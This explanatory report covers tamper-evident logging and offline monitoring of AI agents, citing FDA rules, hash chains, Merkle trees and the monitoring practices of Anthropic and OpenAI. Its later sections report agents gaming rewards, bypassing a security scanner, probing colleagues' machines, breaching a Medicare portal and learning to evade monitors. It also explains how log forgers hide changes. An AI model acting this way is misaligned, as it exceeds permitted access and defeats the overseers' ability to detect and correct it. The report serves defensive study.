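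The two averages imply that models reliably passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so removing that half of the benchmark was bound to nearly double the score. The search for faults also began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and dropping such tasks raises the average even if they are hard rather than faulty. Most of the faults are probably real, because the researchers checked each task by hand and a separate review by Amazon agreed on 20 of the 25. But the 40% score covers only the remaining tasks, and nobody knows what the models would score on repaired versions of the others.

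One of three objections that Kirgis and colleagues answer is that evaluators should simply build better benchmarks. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This is convincing for shortcuts, but less so for the nine policy contradictions in their own case study, which someone could have found by comparing the answer key with the policy before running any agent.

A benchmark is meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and an unexpected shortcut may stop working when the setting changes. This is the reply to the objection that a shortcut is just another way to succeed because only outcomes matter. The reply seems decisive for a laboratory, because an agent that raises a score by copying the answers has contributed nothing to the next model.

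The last objection is that AI models have to read most of the logs, and their judgments need checking too. The paper responds that recognising one specific behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and that an evaluator learns more from close reading than from additional runs. In the case study, GPT-5 caught 92% of the faulty tasks, but a third of the tasks it flagged were sound. With that error rate, a model can reasonably choose which tasks a person should examine, but it shouldn't remove tasks from a benchmark by itself.

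Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that make log-analysis software, which is a reason to read "necessary" with some caution. The practical advice is still sound. An evaluation log should contain everything the agent received, each step it took, and the grader's input, rubric and decision. Reviewers should also check whether a problem affects the score. If agents cheat only on tasks they still fail, the cheating is worrying but doesn't inflate the result.

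### Lessons from drug development

Scientists had rules for keeping trustworthy records long before AI agents existed. In a traditional laboratory notebook, a researcher strikes out a mistake with a single line so that the original stays legible, and a colleague may sign the page as a witness. US drug regulation applies similar principles to computers in 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), which sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will trust electronic records as much as paper ones.

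Part 11 mostly governs records that other FDA rules already require, so it specifies how to keep a record more than which records to keep. An AI laboratory that copied it would still have to decide whether to keep records of discarded runs.

Several of its requirements suit fast exploratory work because software can meet them without slowing anyone down:

- The computer, not the operator, records the time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record.
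- A change must not obscure what was there before. If an agent rescores a model, the old score stays visible.
- The audit trail lasts at least as long as the record it describes.
- Each signature belongs to one person, and nobody else may use it. An agent therefore couldn't sign an approval with Maya's credentials.

A signature must also include its meaning, such as authorship, review or approval. This would be useful in AI research, where "approved" beside a result might mean that somebody reran the experiment or only that they looked at the graph.

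Other requirements in Part 11 fit exploratory research badly. Laboratories would have to validate systems to ensure that they perform accurately and consistently and, where appropriate, check that people carry out steps in a permitted order. A drug manufacturer can do this for a stable process, but an agent may rewrite its analysis code several times an hour, and exploration has no fixed order. A laboratory could instead record everything automatically during exploration and apply the stricter controls when somebody wants to act on a result. For example, when Maya proposes to use the new schedule for the company's next large model, she would freeze the code and the test, repeat the comparison, and have a colleague sign as reviewer.

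Even in the drug industry, enforcement is selective. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), Part 11 remains in force, but the FDA uses discretion in enforcing specified provisions on validation, audit trails, retention and copying.

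## How records are kept complete and unaltered

A reviewer checking whether Tom approved the deletion of his job relies on a record that may be wrong. The software may never have captured the event, someone may have changed a true entry later, or the entry may have been false from the start. A safeguard against one of these failures may do nothing to prevent the others.

| Failure | Example | Safeguards that help |
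|---|---|---|
| Event never recorded | The agent deletes job 8812 through a script that the logger can't see | Recording at the cluster, comparing independent logs, alerts when entries stop arriving |
| True entry changed later | An administrator replaces Tom's name with Maya's in the owner field | Hash chains, signatures, copies held by another team |
| False entry from the start | The agent writes that Tom approved when he didn't | Taking approvals directly from the approval system, showing Tom the entries that name him |

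Most of the cryptography developed for logs protects true entries from later changes. False entries and missing entries are just as much practical problems, and investigators faced both after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on a scale from 0 to 3:

- Level 0, none. Anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace, as in an ordinary text file.
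- Level 1, append-only. The storage system accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones.
- Level 2, hash-chained. Each entry carries a short code that depends on the entry before it, so a change to one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3, signed. The writer adds digital signatures, which an outsider can check without trusting the system that produced the log.

Only two of the surveyed approaches offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection, though several of the others are safety benchmarks, which have little need for lasting evidence.

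The scale is only a rough guide to how safe a log is. An append-only store that another team runs may protect the record better than a hash chain in a file that the agent can rewrite.

### A three-entry hash chain

A hash is a short code that a fixed procedure calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one character almost certainly changes the hash. Many logs use a procedure called SHA-256, which produces 64 characters however long the data are. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

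In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash together. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write this as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hashing procedure and ‖ means joining the two together.

SHA-256 takes too many steps to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy procedure. It multiplies the previous hash by 17, adds the job number in the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

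| Entry | Calculation | Hash (remainder) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paused job 8810 | 17 × 0 + 8810 = 8,810 | 834 |
| 2. Deleted job 8812 | 17 × 834 + 8812 = 22,990 | 59 |
| 3. Started job 8820 | 17 × 59 + 8820 = 9,823 | 850 |

Suppose someone tries to hide the deletion of Tom's job by changing 8812 in the log to 8821, the number of one of Maya's jobs. A reviewer who recalculates the second hash gets 68, but the log contains 59. If the forger also replaces 59 with 68, the reviewer gets 6 for the third hash, but the log contains 850. To escape detection, the forger has to replace every hash from the altered entry to the end of the log.

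A computer can do that in moments because the procedure is public. The forged log then contains the hashes 834, 68 and 6, and all its links are correct. Only a comparison with the original final hash, 850, exposes the change. A hash chain gives little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole file, unless a copy of the latest hash is kept where that person can't reach it.

Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the forger doesn't have to recalculate anything. If the forger cuts off the third entry, the log ends at 59 and both remaining links are still correct. An agent that has just misbehaved has the most reason to remove the newest entries.

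Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. However, the auditor can detect entries missing from the end only if they already know the last hash or the number of entries. The verifier in the researchers' software library counts the entries and reports the first mismatch, so it would not detect the removal of the log's final hour. They also suggest anchoring the log with an outside timestamping service, which would expose the removal of any entries recorded before the most recent anchor.

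### Keys and signatures

A secret key can stop a forger from recalculating the chain. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine that an intruder might take over and that contacts a trusted machine only occasionally. The two machines share a starting key. For each new entry, the untrusted machine does the following:

1. It uses the current key to calculate an authentication code over the latest hash in the chain.
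2. It hashes the key to produce the next key.
3. It erases the old key.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only key 501 and can't reverse the hashing to get the earlier keys, so he can't forge codes for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has the starting key and can recalculate all the later keys from it. If the intruder deletes old entries, he can't replace them, and the trusted machine will detect the loss when it next receives the log.

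This scheme assumes that the intruder gains access after logging has begun. An AI agent may work on the machine from the first log entry, and if it has administrator rights it could copy the starting key. Running the scheme inside the agent's own environment therefore gives a laboratory little protection.

Digital signatures let an outside auditor verify a log without being able to forge it. Authentication codes that use a shared key don't allow this, because anyone who can check a code can also forge one. A signature is made with a private key and checked with a public key, so the auditor needs only the public key. But if the agent can use the private key, it can sign a false history.

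Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log can't show that nobody changed it beforehand. If a laboratory discovers a problem on Monday and signs its logs on Tuesday, the signatures can't rule out an edit made on Monday.

### Why one proof in a million needs 20 hashes

To check one entry in a hash chain against the final hash, a reviewer has to work through every later entry. In a log of a million entries, that means about half a million on average. With a Merkle tree, the reviewer needs only about 20 hashes.

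In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each entry. It hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and then hashes those two results into a single root hash. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The reviewer hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that the result matches the root hash.

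Two supplied hashes are enough for a tree of four entries, and each additional hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Ten hashes are enough for 1,024 entries, and 20 are enough for 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach tested their version on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event belonged to the log took about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. A laboratory could use such a proof to show an outside reviewer that its log records the deletion of job 8812, without handing over the other entries.

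Crosby and Wallach were mainly concerned with an untrusted log operator. Such an operator could show one version of the log to one person and another to the security team, or return to an earlier point and continue with a different history. Each version might still have valid hashes. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an auditor who holds yesterday's root hash demand a short proof that today's log begins with exactly the same entries as yesterday's. Auditors also have to compare root hashes with each other, because two people who have seen different histories will hold different ones.

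If the software tags certain entries as important, the operator can also use the tree to prove that a search has returned every tagged entry. For example, a laboratory could tag each deletion of another person's job, and a reviewer could then be sure of seeing all of these deletions, provided the software had tagged them correctly.

These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors can save effort by checking a random sample of roots, which works well against frequent tampering. An auditor who checks one root in 100 has a more than 99% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 500 roots, but only a 1% chance of catching one who falsifies a single root. A laboratory would do better to check every root automatically, because an investigation may depend on a single entry.

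### Certificate Transparency

The best-known working example is Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging the digital certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's sites, among others, and Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency partly in response. Authorities submit certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees, and since 2018 Chrome and Safari have required evidence that newly issued public certificates have been submitted.

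A log can accept a certificate without establishing whether the website's owner asked for it. If an authority wrongly issues one for Google's site, Google can find it by watching the logs for certificates it never requested.

A laboratory can't publish its agents' records, but it could copy the useful parts of this arrangement. It could send its root hash to an outside body every hour, which would commit it to one version of its records without revealing the entries. It could also notify Tom of every entry that names him as an owner or approver. If an agent falsely recorded his approval, he would be best placed to notice.

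Cryptography can preserve a log entry but can't make it true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could "insert garbage" into their log. Schneier and Kelsey say that nothing can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the logging machine, because the attacker then controls what it writes. They add that an intruder might log a fake attack hours after the real one, which would mislead investigators about when the intrusion began. A laboratory therefore has to make entries trustworthy before the software hashes or signs them.

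### Recording actions outside the agent's reach

The best place to record an action is the system that carries it out. For example, the cluster's controller handles every request to delete a job, so it can record the deletion whether the command came from the agent, a script or a second agent. The servers that run the model can separately record what the model generated. Neither record should be editable from the agent's environment.

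A program can also compare the two records. If the controller recorded a deletion but the session log has no matching command, something acted outside that log. Nian and colleagues found a likely source of such gaps when they scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. One of its community-contributed skills (packages of instructions for the agent) included a command that downloads a script from the internet and immediately runs it. A session log might show only that command and not the actions the script takes.

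Another team should hold the records. Schneier and Kelsey say that a machine with a fast, reliable and constantly available connection can send each log entry to a trusted machine as it writes it. Their key scheme is for machines that are often offline, and the designer decides how often to send entries based on how often an attacker is likely to succeed. Inside a data centre the connection is nearly always available, so a laboratory has little reason to leave entries where an agent could delete them.

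Cryptography can't prevent deletion. To prevent it, Schneier and Kelsey recommend media that a computer can write to but not erase, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who wrote a book about tracking a network intruder, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A modern equivalent is cloud storage that prevents files from being deleted before a set date.

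Separate custody applies separation of duties to the log, so that no single administrator can delete both a job and its record. It doesn't protect outsiders from a company that alters its own records. That is the main reason to send root hashes outside the company.

### Clocks and missing entries

Times from different machines are comparable only if their clocks agree. In the sample record, Tom approved the deletion at 14:31:40 and the cluster deleted the job at 14:32:07. If the approval time came from another machine and the cluster's clock was 40 seconds fast, the deletion really happened at 14:31:27, 13 seconds before he approved it. A reviewer would then wrongly conclude that the agent had followed the rule.

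A laboratory should synchronise its clocks and prevent agents from changing them. It can also establish the order of events without relying on clocks. The controller could require the hash of Tom's approval entry before deleting anything, and copy that hash into its own entry. Nobody can know the hash before the approval entry exists, so the approval must have come before the deletion. Schneier and Kelsey propose linking whole logs in a similar way: machines exchange their latest hashes, and each writes the other's into its own log. A forger who alters one log then has to alter the other too.

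Sequence numbers help to find missing entries. If the controller numbers its entries and the log store receives 4,070 and then 4,072, entry 4,071 is missing. This check can't detect an event that the controller never recorded, and it can't detect the loss of the newest entries until a later one arrives.

Regular signals solve the second of these problems. Each source can send a short entry every minute with its latest sequence number, even if nothing has happened. The log store can then treat a missing signal as a fault and alert someone. Without these signals, it couldn't distinguish an idle agent from a broken logger. An alert alone may come too late, since an agent can delete many jobs in a minute. A laboratory could therefore also pause the agent until records resume, much as Povey's program stopped a session when its log ran out of space.

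The beginning and end of a log need markers too. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the untrusted machine has to register a new log with the trusted machine, so an intruder who deletes the whole file can't claim that it never existed. A closing entry marks a deliberate end. If it is missing, either the session crashed or someone cut the log short, and a reviewer should find out which.

### What investigators can recover from missing records

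Investigators sometimes have to work without good records, especially when someone has copied an agent's text into a report or email without its log. *Auditable Agents* reports experiments on this problem using a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each stretch of text against every key, and treats a lasting change in the best match as the point where another agent took over.

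The method identified who wrote what with over 80% accuracy, compared with less than 33% for two general-purpose language models given only the text. It also recovered the order in which agents followed one another in the text, scoring between 0.91 and 0.95 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect. That order doesn't show which agent instructed which.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. The researchers ran three existing methods for this on transcripts of failed tasks, with and without the hidden signal. The table gives the range across the three methods.

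| Condition of the transcript | Correct agent named, without signal | Correct agent named, with signal |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Boundaries between turns scrambled | 25–34% | 35–37% |
| Agents' names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |

With the names removed, the signal restored roughly half to two-thirds of the accuracy that the same methods achieved on intact transcripts. Even on intact transcripts, the best method named the right agent only slightly more than half the time, which limited how much accuracy the signal could restore.

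The comparison with 0–4% also makes the signal look stronger than it is, because without names in the transcript, the other methods had almost no way to give the right one. In a team of four, guessing at random from a list of names would be right a quarter of the time. One method did better on scrambled transcripts than on intact ones (37% against 33%), so differences of a few points may be noise.

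Finding the step where things went wrong was even harder. With the names removed, the methods found the right step 4% to 15% of the time using the signal, and 3% to 10% without it.

The tests also depended on every agent adding the signal as it wrote and on the auditor having a registry of the keys. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could remove or forge it. A laboratory that can arrange this in advance can also keep ordinary logs, so the method is most useful as a backup for text that leaves the laboratory's systems.

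Nian and colleagues conclude that recovery is "not a substitute for good logging". It can't check whether an agent complied with a rule, repair an altered record, or restore a field that left no trace. If an agent states in its final report only that it freed 64 GPUs, the signal may identify which agent wrote the sentence, but it won't show that the deleted job belonged to Tom or whether he approved the deletion.

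## How records are reviewed after the fact

People never read most records, so a laboratory could hold a complete and unaltered record of how Tom lost job 8812 and never learn that anything went wrong. Agents now produce so many records that another AI model nearly always reads them first, and people see only what that model passes on.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how records are reviewed after an agent's actions have run, which it calls "offline" monitoring. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring.

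### From session to decision

In the deletion example, a review might go as follows:

1. A monitor reads the session and flags it, perhaps because the agent tried twice to get around a block before asking Tom for approval.
2. Other programs discard flags that look like false alarms, then summarise the rest.
3. A person reads what is left and judges whether the agent did something wrong.
4. If it did, someone acts on that judgement by stopping the agent, restoring the job or narrowing the agent's permissions.

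Very few sessions reach the third step. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculated the shares from the companies' own disclosures. Anthropic's offline monitors flag roughly 100,000 sessions a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week on its main platform. People read about 50 sessions a week, which is at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions went forward for review. The two companies count different activity, so these shares don't show which of them reviews more carefully.

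Reading harmless sessions achieves little, so a review can work well even if people read only a small share of the sessions, as long as that share includes the harmful ones.

Safeguards other than monitors can also find problems. Anthropic lists automated checks of pull requests, security monitoring and informal observation by employees among its own, and Tom might notice that his job has gone.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example of the last step. In February the company saw signs that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was earning rewards without completing its tasks. One sign was that it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. Because staff noticed early and had a clean earlier copy of the model, Anthropic had to discard only three days of training. It changed the faulty tasks and resumed from that copy.

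### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. It detects 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds whenever harm is rare.

The monitor flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones. It wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand, but there are so many harmless sessions that more than 99% of its flags are false alarms.

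Reading the 1,009 sessions at ten minutes each takes 168 hours, or a week's work for just over four people. If the team has time for only 50 and picks them at random, it has about a 37% chance of seeing any harmful session. To do better, it needs a filter that ranks harmful sessions higher. When people can review so few sessions, the quality of that filter matters as much as the monitor's detection rate.

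Reading sessions at random, without a monitor, is a much worse use of time. A random 1% of the million is 10,000 sessions, which take ten times as long to read as all the flagged ones. The chance that this sample contains at least one of the 10 harmful sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If reviewers sample 1% of only the sessions the monitor didn't flag, one harmful session is left to find, and the chance that the sample contains it is about 1%.

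Random sampling is also a poor way to measure how much a monitor misses. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are harmful, which could still mean about 300 harmful sessions in the million. Random sampling works better for common problems. If agents break some minor rule in 1% of sessions, the same sample will contain about 100 examples.

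The number of transcripts people can review also limits how many harmful ones they can find, so beyond some point a better monitor only makes the review queue longer. If one in 100,000 of Anthropic's transcripts were harmful, as in the example, the company would have 500 to 1,000 harmful transcripts a week, and its reviewers would see at most 50 of them. The true rate may be far lower, though, and one review can settle many similar cases.

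### What the published figures leave out

Losses compound across the stages of review. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions, the filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they then see. The whole process catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of harmful sessions. A company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions while about half of them led to no action.

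Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI's main objection to current disclosure is that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison leaves out any harmful sessions that employees missed. If ten sessions are harmful and employees notice only the four obvious ones, a monitor that catches only those four still scores 100%.

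GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either system works overall, and makes five recommendations. The right-hand column draws mostly on Pistillo and colleagues.

| GovAI's recommendation | What is public |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment | Anthropic describes coverage of its most-used platform; OpenAI says it covers "most" deployment settings |
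| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach a person | Anthropic gives only the share that its monitors flag |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | Neither company has published a test of its reviewers |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Anthropic says reviews almost always happen within a week; OpenAI has given times for single incidents |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | This concerns the design of the tests, so no one figure would settle it |

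Multiplying the first three figures would give the share of harmful sessions that the process catches. In the example, if monitors read only 80% of the activity, that share falls from 50% to 40%.

#### Activity that no monitor reads

Coverage has been a weakness. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls by subagents (agents started by other agents), as well as traffic outside Claude Code. Anthropic had also generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact, though it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. At OpenAI, the monitors that read models' reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident.

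A gap in the monitoring of evaluations is a concern because some evaluations remove a model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do. In August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

The remaining gaps in monitoring probably aren't spread evenly. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes laboratories where a monitor covers almost all internal coding traffic and the rest is concentrated in custom or local setups. Researchers tend to build these for unusual work, so an unmonitored 2% of traffic could contain much more than 2% of the risk. This is why GovAI asks for separate figures for each type of deployment.

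A gap in the logs can also be mistaken for good behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that stopped a safety filter from blocking messages and turned off the logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, flagged messages on the platforms where contractors rated the models never reached a reviewer. These were people's chats, not agent sessions, but a laboratory that made the same mistake with agents would see no flags and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

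Pistillo and colleagues add that agents have sometimes run with monitoring disabled. A laboratory should therefore compare the number of sessions its monitors read with the number its model servers handled, and investigate any difference.

#### Testing the people who review

The third recommendation matters because reviewers make mistakes too. In the example, they see about 111 false alarms for each harmful session, so they have good reason to expect the next flag to be false.

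Anthropic uses automated checks to flag faults in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. By the spring, the checks were flagging faulty environments faster than people could judge them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. During a month-long freeze in April, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Real cases are probably much rarer in agent sessions, so reviewers of those sessions could be at least as quick to dismiss correct flags.

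Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps for agent sessions, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting known flaws among real sessions and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Airport security in the United States similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which tests both companies' monitors, so they have some interest in demand for this kind of work. Their proposal is still good, because when harm is rare there are few other ways to measure how often it is missed.

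The extra work seems manageable. If a laboratory plants 5 test sessions among the 50 its reviewers read each week, it has 50 test cases after ten weeks. If reviewers catch 40 of them, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to show whether human review works reasonably well, but not to detect a small decline.

The score is probably somewhat inflated, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. It also depends on GovAI's last recommendation. If the planted attacks are cruder than those a capable agent would attempt, a high score is weak evidence that real attacks would be caught.

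### Reading the whole session

A monitor that judges each action separately can miss harm that only the sequence reveals. Suppose Maya asks an agent to raise a small model's score on a test, and the agent does the following:

- It lists the files in the evaluation folder.
- It opens the file that contains the test's answers.
- It adds 200 new examples to the training data.
- It starts a training run of the size Maya approved.

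Agents routinely do each of these things. But if the 200 examples come from the answer file, the agent has trained the model on the test, and the higher score is worthless. A monitor can recognise this only if it reads the steps together and compares the new examples with the contents of the file. It also needs to see Maya's instruction, since she might have asked for a contaminated model as part of an experiment.

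Judging actions one at a time also produces more false alarms than judging whole sessions. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and a session has 200 of them, it will flag about 18% of harmless sessions, assuming its errors are independent. In a million harmless sessions, that is about 180,000 flagged sessions, compared with 1,000 when the monitor judges each session once with the same error rate.

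OpenAI reached a similar view after it paused its long-running internal model, which had got past a security scanner. It had designed many of its controls around single actions, but this model could work for days or weeks. OpenAI then built a session monitor that checks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit the user set.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. In another case, the model detected that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its owner's other machines, then tried and failed to log in to colleagues'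 machines.

"Low severity" seems right for what happened in those cases, but less clearly so for what the model attempted. A reviewer who grades only the outcome will underrate an attempt that failed by luck. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate, and it had built the safeguards in response to incidents like those it replayed. It cautions that a replayed model may not attempt the same thing again, so a replay without incident doesn't prove that the safeguards worked. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

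#### The power to pause

OpenAI's monitor can also pause a session, which falls between logging and approval. The agent acts without anyone's permission until the pause, then can do nothing more until the user reviews the session and decides whether to continue.

In Maya's example, a monitor that paused the session after the agent copied the answers would save the cost of the training run and prevent the false result. Maya would only have to remove 200 examples. An approval gate would have had to stop the agent at the answer file, before there was much reason for suspicion, and a review the next day would have come after the run. A false alarm also does little harm, because the agent keeps its work and can resume. Still, OpenAI found that its first version interrupted too readily, and has been tuning it since.

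The weak point is the user, who wants the task finished and may resume it without much thought. When a session could affect other people's jobs or the company's next model, it would be safer to send the alert to someone else as well.

Anthropic chose a stricter response for its evaluations. Its new classifier checks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape the test environment, or that unexpectedly obtains internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task makes sense for evaluations because they are easy to repeat and a model outside its test environment can do harm quickly. Ending a task over a false alarm would be more disruptive three weeks into a research project.

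Anthropic modified the version it uses in training so that the model has no incentive to evade it. Otherwise the model might learn to avoid being flagged while keeping the behaviour, as OpenAI's model often did when the company penalised it for writing about cheating. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which could make that reasoning weaker evidence for monitors and reviewers.

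Reviewers who read whole sessions still miss harm that spans several of them. If one agent puts the test answers into a shared dataset and another trains a model on it a week later, neither session looks wrong. To find this kind of problem, reviewers need the provenance records that link a result to its data.

### How long detection takes

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. OpenAI has published times for all three in one incident, in which an agent reached a chatbot outside the company. Its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the company did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. Because detection and the start of review took only 18 minutes of the nearly three hours, a faster monitor would have made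 little difference. Giving the reviewer the authority and means to stop the run immediately might have saved most of the time.

Delays could grow in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to clear at 50 a week. This is probably too pessimistic, because 50 is the number of cases Anthropic reviews in a normal week, and its staff may be able to review more. If each session took ten minutes, 21 people could read 5,000 in a week. But the laboratory would have to find 21 people who could understand the sessions, and the agents might still be running in the meantime.

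#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an evaluation. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a public statistics portal for Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme, and got into files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

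| Date (2026) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |

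OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. So the record existed from the start, but the company took up to 55 days to discover the incident in it and at least 29 more to tell the agency.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and the agency rated the impact as low. But the flaw stayed open for 89 days, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. The agency also had to search logs that were nearly three months old to check whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described.

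The 29-day delay is the hardest part to defend. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It makes sense to investigate fully before judging why the agent acted as it did, but that is a poor reason to delay a warning, because the agency only needed to know where the flaw was to close it.

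The agency lost time as well. OpenAI sent its message to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the responsible minister admitted the handling could improve, and that the inbox attracted hoaxes. Her staff also had a base-rate problem, since a genuine report that an AI agent had broken into the portal would have looked much like the hoaxes. A laboratory that finds harm to an outsider should contact a named person and confirm that the person has understood the report.

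#### Searching old records

Retrospective searches find things that routine monitoring missed, but they take a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search for cases in which models had reached the open internet. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review. People would have needed more than 1.5 million hours to read them at ten minutes each, so Anthropic used its own models for much of the work.

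In August, the search turned up one incident from January. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it would have had none left from January to search.

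## What logging costs in speed, storage and privacy

Keeping records long enough to search them later costs money, and the records can do harm if the wrong person reads them. The time it takes to write them is a smaller problem than either of these.

### Milliseconds against hours

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules before it runs. The program allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, then adds the decision to a signed, hash-chained log. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, with a 99th percentile of 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is under 1% of even a one-second response.

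The test ran on a local deployment, where messages don't cross a busy network. The timing included extracting the text of each call, the trip to the checking program and back, classification and the rule check. Yuan and colleagues don't mention signing the log entry or saving it to permanent storage, so the figure may leave out some of the time that recording takes.

Saving an entry can take far longer than creating it. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), an audit entry took 39 to 56 microseconds (millionths of a second) in a test system that kept entries in memory, but 6.34 milliseconds in a real product that wrote them to a database. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for a hash-chained entry. Saving each entry so that it survives a restart would take about a millisecond, which the design leaves out for now. A very fast logger may therefore lose its newest entries in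 a crash.

Even with a database write, the delay is small. The table shows the time added to 1,000 calls if every call is typical. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) gives the range for an AI check, and the 20 seconds for a person is an assumption.

| Step before each call | Time added to 1,000 calls |
|---|---|
| Rule check (8.3 ms) | 8 seconds |
| Rule check and database write (about 15 ms) | 15 seconds |
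| Check by an AI model (150–500 ms) | 2.5 to 8 minutes |
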